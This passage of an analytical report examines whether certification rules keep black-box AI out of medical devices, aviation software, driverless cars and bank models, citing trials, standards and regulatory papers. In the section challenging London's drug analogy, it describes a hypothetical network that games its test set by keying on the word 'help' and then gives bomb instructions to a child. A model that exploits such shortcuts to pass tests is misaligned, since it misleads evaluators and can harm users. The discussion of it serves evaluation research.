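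The apparent contradiction may come from what the FDA counts as a generative AI device. Patients tell the UpDoc app about their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A fixed algorithm then calculates insulin instructions within limits their doctor sets. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that takes devices through FDA review, notes that the public record identifies no language model and describes the product as a drug-dose calculator. The FDA may therefore not regard UpDoc as a generative AI device, although neither the agency nor the company has publicly settled the question.

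UpDoc is the best medical example of an assurable component helping a black box into a regulated market. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) in under three months, with no clinical testing in the application. Its change control plan requires any update to preserve the deterministic dosing logic. A company that let the language model choose the dose would probably have needed a De Novo request and more evidence. But the assurance covers only part of the product. If the language model interprets a spoken blood sugar reading of 115 as 150, the algorithm will calculate a dose for the wrong number. Much of the app's appeal is presumably the conversation, which a fixed algorithm could not hold on its own.

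Companies are also adapting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reusable for many tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports a 510(k) clearance for software derived from a foundation model. The software detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. Developers can test such a product separately on each type of abnormality, much as they test older image software.

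Software that drafts whole radiology reports is harder to test because the number of possible reports is practically unlimited. In November 2026, the FDA gave Harrison.ai's drafting software a breakthrough designation, the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives the software priority in review but doesn't permit sales. The same month, a2z Radiology AI announced that a European notified body had certified its software to support report drafting from CT scans. The software detects 182 findings, and the company says it evaluated each against criteria set in advance. A hospital's reporting system can turn the list of findings into a draft, but a radiologist must still review the entire scan. The a2z software isn't cleared in the United States.

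### How the FDA might test a chatbot

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. In its announcement, the FDA describes an approach to evaluation inspired by how physicians are trained and assessed. Medical schools test doctors' knowledge and judgement and supervise their practice, without examining their brains or testing them on every case they might meet. Others watch for problems later.

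The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Software that only provides information carries little risk when it suggests a cream for poison ivy, but much more when it advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital. For software that acts autonomously, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

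A developer would first run the finished product through a large set of artificial tests. These might check whether it recognises emergencies, expresses uncertainty, asks the right follow-up questions, and gives consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. They would also check for overcaution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, from old patient records to a trial with patients. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

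None of this requires understanding the network. The FDA proposes letting makers of foundation models voluntarily submit confidential details of their architecture and training data. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A regulator that did so would admit a larger share of black-box systems without making them any easier to analyse.

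The FDA's discussion paper does not change the rules, however. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper isn't even draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away. The law firm adds that the FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, several years before it issued formal guidance. Companies may again learn the standard from individual clearances before the FDA publishes it.

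### IDx-DR and the eye clinic

The FDA was willing to accept test results well before language models. In April 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, through its De Novo pathway. The system photographs the retinas of people with diabetes and decides whether they should see an eye specialist. It was the first AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised that doesn't need a doctor to interpret the images.

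*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff photographed their eyes after brief training. An independent reading centre examined more extensive images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared its results with the software's.

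Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be a little below the target. IDx-DR obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants.

The software missed about one in eight people with the disease, and the FDA still let it work without a doctor. That error rate would be unacceptable in a system that had to fail less than once in a million demands. Eye screening can tolerate it because many patients would realistically get no examination otherwise, and those the software misses can come back for another test. When the tolerable error rate is in percentage points, a few hundred patients are enough to measure it usefully. This is probably the main reason medicine can approve black-box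 AI on the basis of test results.

IDx-DR is partly a black box. It has separate detectors for recognised signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as tiny bleeds in the retina, and another learned component combines their outputs. A doctor can understand this overall design, but the neural networks inside the detectors are opaque.

### MASAI and breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening on a much larger scale. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

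In the AI group, commercial software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post reports that the software's developers had trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 scans.

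The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. A high rate suggests that screening is missing tumours.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The headline claim of a 12% cut is too strong. The ratio between the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a modest increase. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers against 93. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a chosen margin of 20%, and it did, with the upper end of the interval just inside that margin. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

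The gain in efficiency is clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. A health service short of radiologists might value the saved time even if cancer detection stayed the same.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested a black box working with people and can't establish how safe the software would be alone. It does show that an opaque system can create value in a demanding public programme before anyone has worked out how it works. To have a negative penalty here, a rival system that doctors could analyse completely would have to beat this arrangement, not standard reading.

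### Does anyone need to know why it works?

The philosopher Alex John London defends this way of judging medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before scientists explained how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that requiring AI to explain its decisions would hold it to a standard that medicine doesn't apply elsewhere. If the explainable system is less accurate, choosing it would give patients worse care.

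London also thinks explanations can give false reassurance. Medical theories are often incomplete, and doctors have adopted treatments that made sense in theory but proved useless or harmful in trials. He would rather have careful evidence that a system is accurate at a particular task, and rules confining it to that task. His argument supports devices like IDx-DR much more than general-purpose chatbots.

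Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, challenge the comparison with drugs. They accept that drugs can have side effects nobody understands, but argue that regulators still use the best available causal theory to decide which tests matter. Regulators can infer from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. Researchers likewise use biology and chemistry to choose patients for a drug trial, including people of different weights if body weight affects the dose.

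Deep learning has no comparable theory for predicting which cases a network will treat as similar. One example in the paper is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In the test set, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A network could get a perfect score by detecting that word, then give bomb instructions to a child whose request doesn't contain it. Testers who don't know what the network relies on can't tell that they need to include dangerous requests without the word "help". Real networks have learned similar shortcuts, including one that labelled every sports picture as tennis.

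The toy example leaves out random sampling, which a medical regulator can use. If testers draw patients at random from the population that will use a device, they can estimate its error rate there statistically, whatever the network relies on. They don't need a causal theory as long as future patients, cameras and clinics are like those in the trial. MASAI took place within a national screening programme, so Swedish officials have good reason to expect similar results from the same software and kind of mammograms.

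A network may become less accurate when conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a manufacturer sells the software in a country where the disease looks different at the time of screening. Knowing what the network relies on would help predict whether this will happen. Without that knowledge, someone has to test the network again or watch its results closely. London's case is therefore strongest for a narrow task in a stable setting. The objection from Stanovsky and colleagues is strongest for a system that accepts almost any question, and the FDA acknowledges that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all.

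Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval whenever deep learning makes a high-risk decision. Breast screening with a radiologist would meet this rule, but autonomous eye screening might not, even though it has been tested in a trial. The rule would leave black-box AI a smaller medical market than the FDA already allows.

### Authorised but little used

Many authorised AI devices don't appear to have spread quickly, which suggests that certification isn't the main obstacle. IntuitionLabs cites a mid-2024 trade report that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices. The FDA's list had about 950 entries at the time, so roughly 1% had their own payment.

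Hospitals can still buy AI from their general budgets if it saves staff time, so the payment figure understates use. Insurance claims are also a partial measure, because they miss tools without a separate billing code. For *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American claims from 2018 to 2023. Only AI for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease had passed 10,000 claims. Adoption has probably grown since, but billed use lagged far behind permission in that period.

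A manufacturer can get 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an earlier one. An insurer is more likely to ask whether patients do better, and very few manufacturers have the outcome data to answer. In that respect, certification may be too easy to be the main obstacle to adoption. A proof that software meets its specification wouldn't show that patients live longer or that the hospital saves money.

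Assurance could also lower hospitals' costs. Lee and Youn note that hospitals need to validate software on their own data, monitor it for declining performance and decide who is responsible for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". Hospitals might spend less on validation and monitoring if they could see which features a model uses and predict when it will fail. The size of any saving is unknown, and a transparent model would still need some local testing.

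Certification does look like a bottleneck for generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most such products are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies are choosing administrative work, for example, because nobody wants to be the first to find out what the FDA will require. But the head of Aidoc, which makes radiology AI, said specific guidance would be helpful rather than critical. Uncertainty about the FDA's requirements seems to be as much of an obstacle as the requirements themselves.

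Black-box systems also reach patients by routes that avoid certification. The glucose sensor maker Dexcom added generative AI wellness advice in 2024 and said it didn't need to submit the feature for review. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts some products, including an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy, from premarket authorisation while their makers collect real-world data. General chatbots fall outside the agency's remit unless their makers sell them for medical purposes, and many people already use them for mental health support. An estimate of the value lost when regulation keeps black-box AI out of medicine has to account for this use.

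### Which medical uses are closed?

The table sorts uses by the main obstacle in late 2026. Some uses belong in more than one row because a product can lack both convincing evidence and a willing payer.

| Position of black-box systems | Medical uses |
| --- | --- |
| Open | Finding abnormalities on scans for a radiologist; sorting urgent scans; supporting breast screening; autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease; conversation around a fixed insulin-dosing rule |
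| Closed or restricted for want of assurance | Open-ended diagnosis by a chatbot; choosing treatment without a doctor; AI therapy sold as a medical device outside a pilot |
| Held back for other reasons | Authorised tools without payment or evidence of patient benefit; specialties without enough digitised data; tools that hospitals lack the staff to monitor or fit into their work |

Counts of authorised devices can't be used to convert this table into an admission share, because they don't measure value. Medical image reading is largely open to black-box AI. But if most of the future value of medical AI lies in systems that diagnose and treat people on their own, black boxes are still excluded from a large part of the market, even with more than 1,600 authorisations.

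Nobody has an assurable system that can hold an open-ended consultation and choose a treatment as well as a good doctor, so for now those uses are closed to both kinds of AI. Interpretable models may compete well on narrower clinical predictions, but developers can usually seek certification for black boxes there too. The more immediate opportunity is to combine the two, as UpDoc did. A simple rule that engineers can check controls the dangerous decision, and a language model handles the conversation.

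## Does certification keep black-box AI out of aircraft and cars?

Certification keeps black-box AI out of the most critical jobs in an aircraft, but regulators have let driverless cars onto public roads. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not yet accept a trained network in any component whose failure could destroy an aircraft or seriously endanger the people aboard. Driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo had covered 271 million miles by June 2026. Both sectors have to guard against rare, deadly failures, whereas eye screening can tolerate error rates of several per cent.

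### How airborne software gets approved

Most software on a certified aircraft follows DO-178C, a standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. Engineers first work out how severe the effects of a failure would be. That severity determines the software's assurance level, and higher levels require more evidence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Maximum probability per flight hour | Code the tests must exercise |
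| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, taken both ways |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or a much heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No strict limit | No set amount |

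Level E covers software that has no effect on safety. The probabilities come from the rules for aircraft systems and apply to the failure, whatever causes it. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software.

Suppose an aircraft's software is required to sound an alarm when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each and record the links in both directions, which is called traceability. An auditor can then find the code for any requirement and the requirement behind any line of code. Code with no requirement behind it might do something nobody intended.

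The engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, called structural coverage. At level A, three tests are enough for the alarm: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up. The alarm should sound only in the first case, and each of the other two differs from it in one condition. If no test reaches some part of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

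### What a trained network cannot supply

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics companies, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks don't fit this process because their intended behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements. For example, a network that finds runways in camera images learns from labelled pictures because nobody can write down everything that makes a patch of pixels a runway. An engineer can require it to find 99% of runways, but that doesn't specify what it should do with any particular image.

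Traceability then fails at the code. The program that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer can link a particular weight to a particular requirement.

Structural coverage fails for neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. If the alarm program had a separate branch for snow, an engineer would notice that no test had reached it, but a network that misreads snow-covered runways has no untested branch to notice.

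Developers can still supply a good deal of evidence. A finished network gives consistent answers to similar inputs. Engineers can freeze it, document its training, measure its accuracy on new data, and check that it behaves the same on the aircraft's small computer as on the machines that trained it. But Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that high accuracy is not enough for certification. Developers also have to establish the network's limits and show what happens in rare weather or when a sensor fails.

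### Three billion hours

Testing can't make up for the missing understanding at level A. The earlier calculation of failure-free runs also applies to aircraft, with hours of flight in place of runs. To be 95% confident that failures occur at a rate of no more than λ per hour, a tester needs t hours without one, where

t ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one in a billion, t is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years, and a thousand simulators running continuously would need more than 300 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the tester doesn't fix the fault.

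Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a common shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority result. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their small failure probabilities to get a much smaller one. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and proving that the versions are independent would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

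Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion even for conventional flight software. Regulators accept such software because they trust the disciplined process of writing and checking it, and its long record of safe flying. A trained network lacks that process, and its developers can't replace it with testing.

Lower levels require less testing. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on a hundred simulators. The practical limit of testing therefore lies somewhere around levels B and C, close to the limit aviation authorities have set for machine learning.

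### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and only if the network is trained before installation and doesn't keep learning in flight. For these uses, EASA has developed "learning assurance", a counterpart to DO-178C for systems built from data. Developers have to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, test the system on independent data and set a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new cases. They also have to provide some explanation of its output. Where nobody can fully understand the internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures, so even the stricter regulator doesn't rule out black boxes.

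None of this is binding law yet. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover AI that assists people or works alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

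In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its latest concept paper to guide applicants in the meantime. EASA (2026) says the draft extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present. It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. Proponents of assurable AI often favour such systems, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposed rules leave knowledge-based systems for later. Developers can still certify hand-written logic as conventional software. More ambitious systems that are easier to analyse do not yet have a quicker route to approval.

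The industry's own standard is also late. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main standard for machine learning is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A or B.

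In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours learning from individual projects, starting with functions where a failure would do little harm. It is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants evidence of properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how well the data cover the valid range of inputs. Engineers can measure most of these properties without understanding why the network gives a particular answer.

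### An adviser on cruising altitude

The FAA has already agreed on how to certify one network. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics and employs Cofer, developed a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which sets out what evidence the agency will accept for a new kind of technology. This approval does not certify a finished product.

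The altitude adviser is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore it. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so the network doesn't have to undergo one of the tests that would be meaningless for it. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry speaker describing the project argues that engineers should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. "The pilot doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software," he says. That is reasonable for advice about fuel, because engineers can observe enough of the behaviour to judge it, but they can't do so for a level A function.

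European approvals have taken longer than developers hoped. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss start-up Daedalean expected its camera system for spotting other aircraft to be certified by early 2025. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection systems. These products warn or advise pilots, so conventional software and people would still control the aircraft even if several were approved.

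Black-box AI faces fewer restrictions on the ground than in the aircraft. In a 2026 paper for the UN's civil aviation organisation, EASA suggests that AI tools may need no special qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft code if the code then went through the usual checks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also lists predictive maintenance and crew management among the current uses of AI in aviation.

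### ACAS Xu

Researchers have shown that it is sometimes possible to prove properties of a neural network even if the network would fail the DO-178C process. Their example was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system the FAA was developing for drones. Its seven inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advice. It chooses between five kinds of advice: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

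Engineers had calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many certified aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table. The version that researchers later verified consisted of 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reached the same altitude. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers, and all 45 together took up less than 3 megabytes.

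Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues then checked the networks with a verification program, Reluplex, which they described in *Reluplex* (2017). The user describes a set of situations and a rule, and the program searches the set for a situation that breaks the rule. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the rule for the whole set, including every situation that falls between test cases.

The search is hard because each neuron either passes on a positive number or replaces a negative one with zero, so 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. For any single combination, a program can solve the rest with ordinary linear algebra and inequalities. Reluplex starts without choosing a case for each neuron, repairs any neuron whose output turns out to be wrong, and considers the two cases separately only when repairs keep failing. This usually lets it rule out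 huge numbers of combinations at once.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, do not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If it is far away and much slower, keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
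| If it is far enough away, advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If it is far above or below and the last advice was a weak left turn, advise the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Found a violation | 11 hours |

Finding the violation is as useful as the proofs, because a tester choosing situations at random could easily have missed it. A supplement to DO-178C lets engineers replace some tests with mathematical proofs, so such evidence could fit into certification.

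But proving these rules does not prove that drones will avoid collisions. Each rule covers one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft respond. The networks were tiny, with about 13,000 weights each, and some checks still took days. Researchers could define "straight ahead and approaching" in numbers because the networks had only a handful of inputs, all with a clear physical meaning. Nobody has an equally precise definition of what a runway looks like in a million-pixel image.

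ACAS Xu also had an assurable version from the start, because engineers could look up every entry in the original table. The networks used less memory but did not make the system safer, and a more powerful onboard computer would have reduced their advantage. The case supports the view that assurable systems can compete on narrow, well-defined tasks, but it gives no reason to expect the same for vision.

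### How driverless cars reach American roads

American law has no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls after the vehicles go on sale. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no driving test for software. A company can fit an ordinary car with sensors and a neural network without first showing NHTSA that the network drives well.

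States control access to the roads. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A different agency licenses companies to carry passengers. Arizona has asked for much less, mainly written statements that a driverless car complies with traffic law and can bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. A company that enters the market this way avoids the cost of prior approval but could lose its whole business after one crash.

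### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars use neural networks to interpret their surroundings, along with detailed maps and more conventional software. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers based on 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
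| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

On these figures, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have been in about 58. The improvement was smallest for rear-end injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

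The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment matters little to the conclusion, since without it the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

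Waymo did the analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and its crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires by law. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The comparison has larger limits. The cities get little or no snow, and the cars rely on roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). The totals combine many versions of the software, so they don't establish the safety of the latest one. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, usually in older cars. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly addresses the last point by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

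Deaths are harder to judge. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The formula is the same as for aircraft, with 3 divided by the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but one fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

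Waymo has nonetheless kept expanding, and by July 2026 anyone could hail one of its cars in more than ten cities. Insurers seem willing to support the expansion. Waymo said in a blog post that it is working with Allianz Partners on insurance and claims for planned services in London and Munich.

### The UN and British rules

Most countries outside North America approve vehicles before sale, and they are now preparing to allow driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 sets the conditions for approving vehicles. A parallel text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), contains common requirements that countries such as the United States can write into their own law.

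The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Auditors examine how the company manages safety, and the company must record data and monitor its vehicles after they enter service. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer could apparently meet all these conditions with a neural network that nobody can explain.

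Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Waymo's published record doesn't quite show that its cars meet the British or the UN test, because its benchmark is the average driver, who is not always careful or competent. The company says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone.

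### Why cars got in

Self-certification explains why driverless taxis appeared first in the United States, but it can't be the whole reason regulators accept them, because the UN and British systems require approval in advance and still allow black-box AI.

A more important reason is probably that regulators can measure whether a car is safe enough. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the American death rate that RAND used is about one death in 3 million hours of driving. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is about 300 times stricter, though the comparison is rough because that limit applies separately to each type of failure and one failure could kill hundreds of people. Serious injuries on the road are more common than deaths. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, about 14 million miles without a serious injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars have them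 no more often than human drivers do, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week.

Cars and aircraft also differ in what the AI would replace. A driverless taxi replaces a person who may be tired, drunk or looking at a phone, so an imperfect machine can still save lives. A neural network in charge of an airliner's flight controls would replace software that almost never fails, so it would have to fail just as rarely to avoid making flying less safe.

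Black-box AI is also easier to introduce gradually in cars. A company can start with a safety driver on a few quiet streets, and a car can usually stop if its software can't handle a situation, which an airliner can't do in mid-air. The FAA hopes to get some of the same benefit by trying AI first on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. If those trials produce enough evidence, more of aviation could open to black-box AI, as roads did.

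### Which uses are closed?

The table gives the position in late 2026. As in medicine, some uses have more than one obstacle.

| Position of black-box systems | Uses in aircraft and cars |
| --- | --- |
| Open | Robotaxis in cities that permit them; aviation tools whose output someone fully checks; predictive maintenance and crew planning |
| Opening case by case | Low-risk advice to pilots, such as cruising altitude; warnings about traffic or runway overruns |
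| Closed for want of assurance | Flight controls and other functions at levels A and B; networks that go on learning in flight |
| Closed or held back for other reasons | Robotaxis where the law is not ready, the roads are unmapped or heavy snow is common; aircraft functions that would cost too much to certify separately in Europe and America |

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of certifying twice could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft unless the FAA and EASA agree on a common process. Assurable systems could face the same obstacle, because a developer with a new kind of system might have to satisfy both regulators even if the system were fully analysable.

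Flight controls are the clearest example so far of a market that black-box AI can't enter because nobody can assure it. But conventional software already does that job, so assurable AI would have to do it better to add much value. Bezzecchi and colleagues want machine learning mainly for tasks that conventional engineering handles badly, such as seeing in poor visibility or finding casualties from the air. Those tasks depend on recognising things in images, and that is also the kind of task for which engineers find it hardest to write a provable specification.

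## Do financial rules keep black-box AI out of banking and lending?

Financial rules allow black-box AI in most of banking. Regulators rarely have to approve a model before a bank uses it, so most of finance has no equivalent of aircraft certification. Instead, banks must control the risks of their models, treat customers fairly and give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The duty to give reasons comes closest to requiring an assurable system, but many lenders meet it by using a second program to estimate which facts counted against the applicant.

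### Model risk

A bank that builds a model to predict which borrowers will default can normally start using it without outside approval. Supervisors, the officials who inspect banks, may look at the model later. For 15 years, American supervisors worked from a 2011 Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. Banks were supposed to check that a model's design made sense, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and have experts independent of the developers challenge the work.

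In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps these checks but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

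The new guidance gives banks plenty of freedom to use opaque models. Where it isn't practical to evaluate the theory behind a model, a bank can use interpretability measures, which estimate how the inputs affect the output, or compare the model with others. Complexity is still treated as a source of risk, so a complicated model in an important role needs more scrutiny. Simple rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it doesn't count as a model. This exclusion resembles the American exemption for medical software whose reasoning a doctor can review, but it can't save a bank much money because nobody enforces the guidance.

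The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. These are the most opaque AI systems in American banks, which have to work out suitable controls for themselves. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems.

Bank capital models are one important exception to the lack of advance approval. Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, but in the European Union a supervisor must approve such a model first. In 2025 the European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to these models. The section expects banks to keep the models explainable and to weigh complexity against better performance. The losses that matter most here come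 in severe recessions, and a bank may have data on only one or two. As with flight controls, rare failures are hard to test for, so supervisors have more reason to care how the system works.

### Why was I refused?

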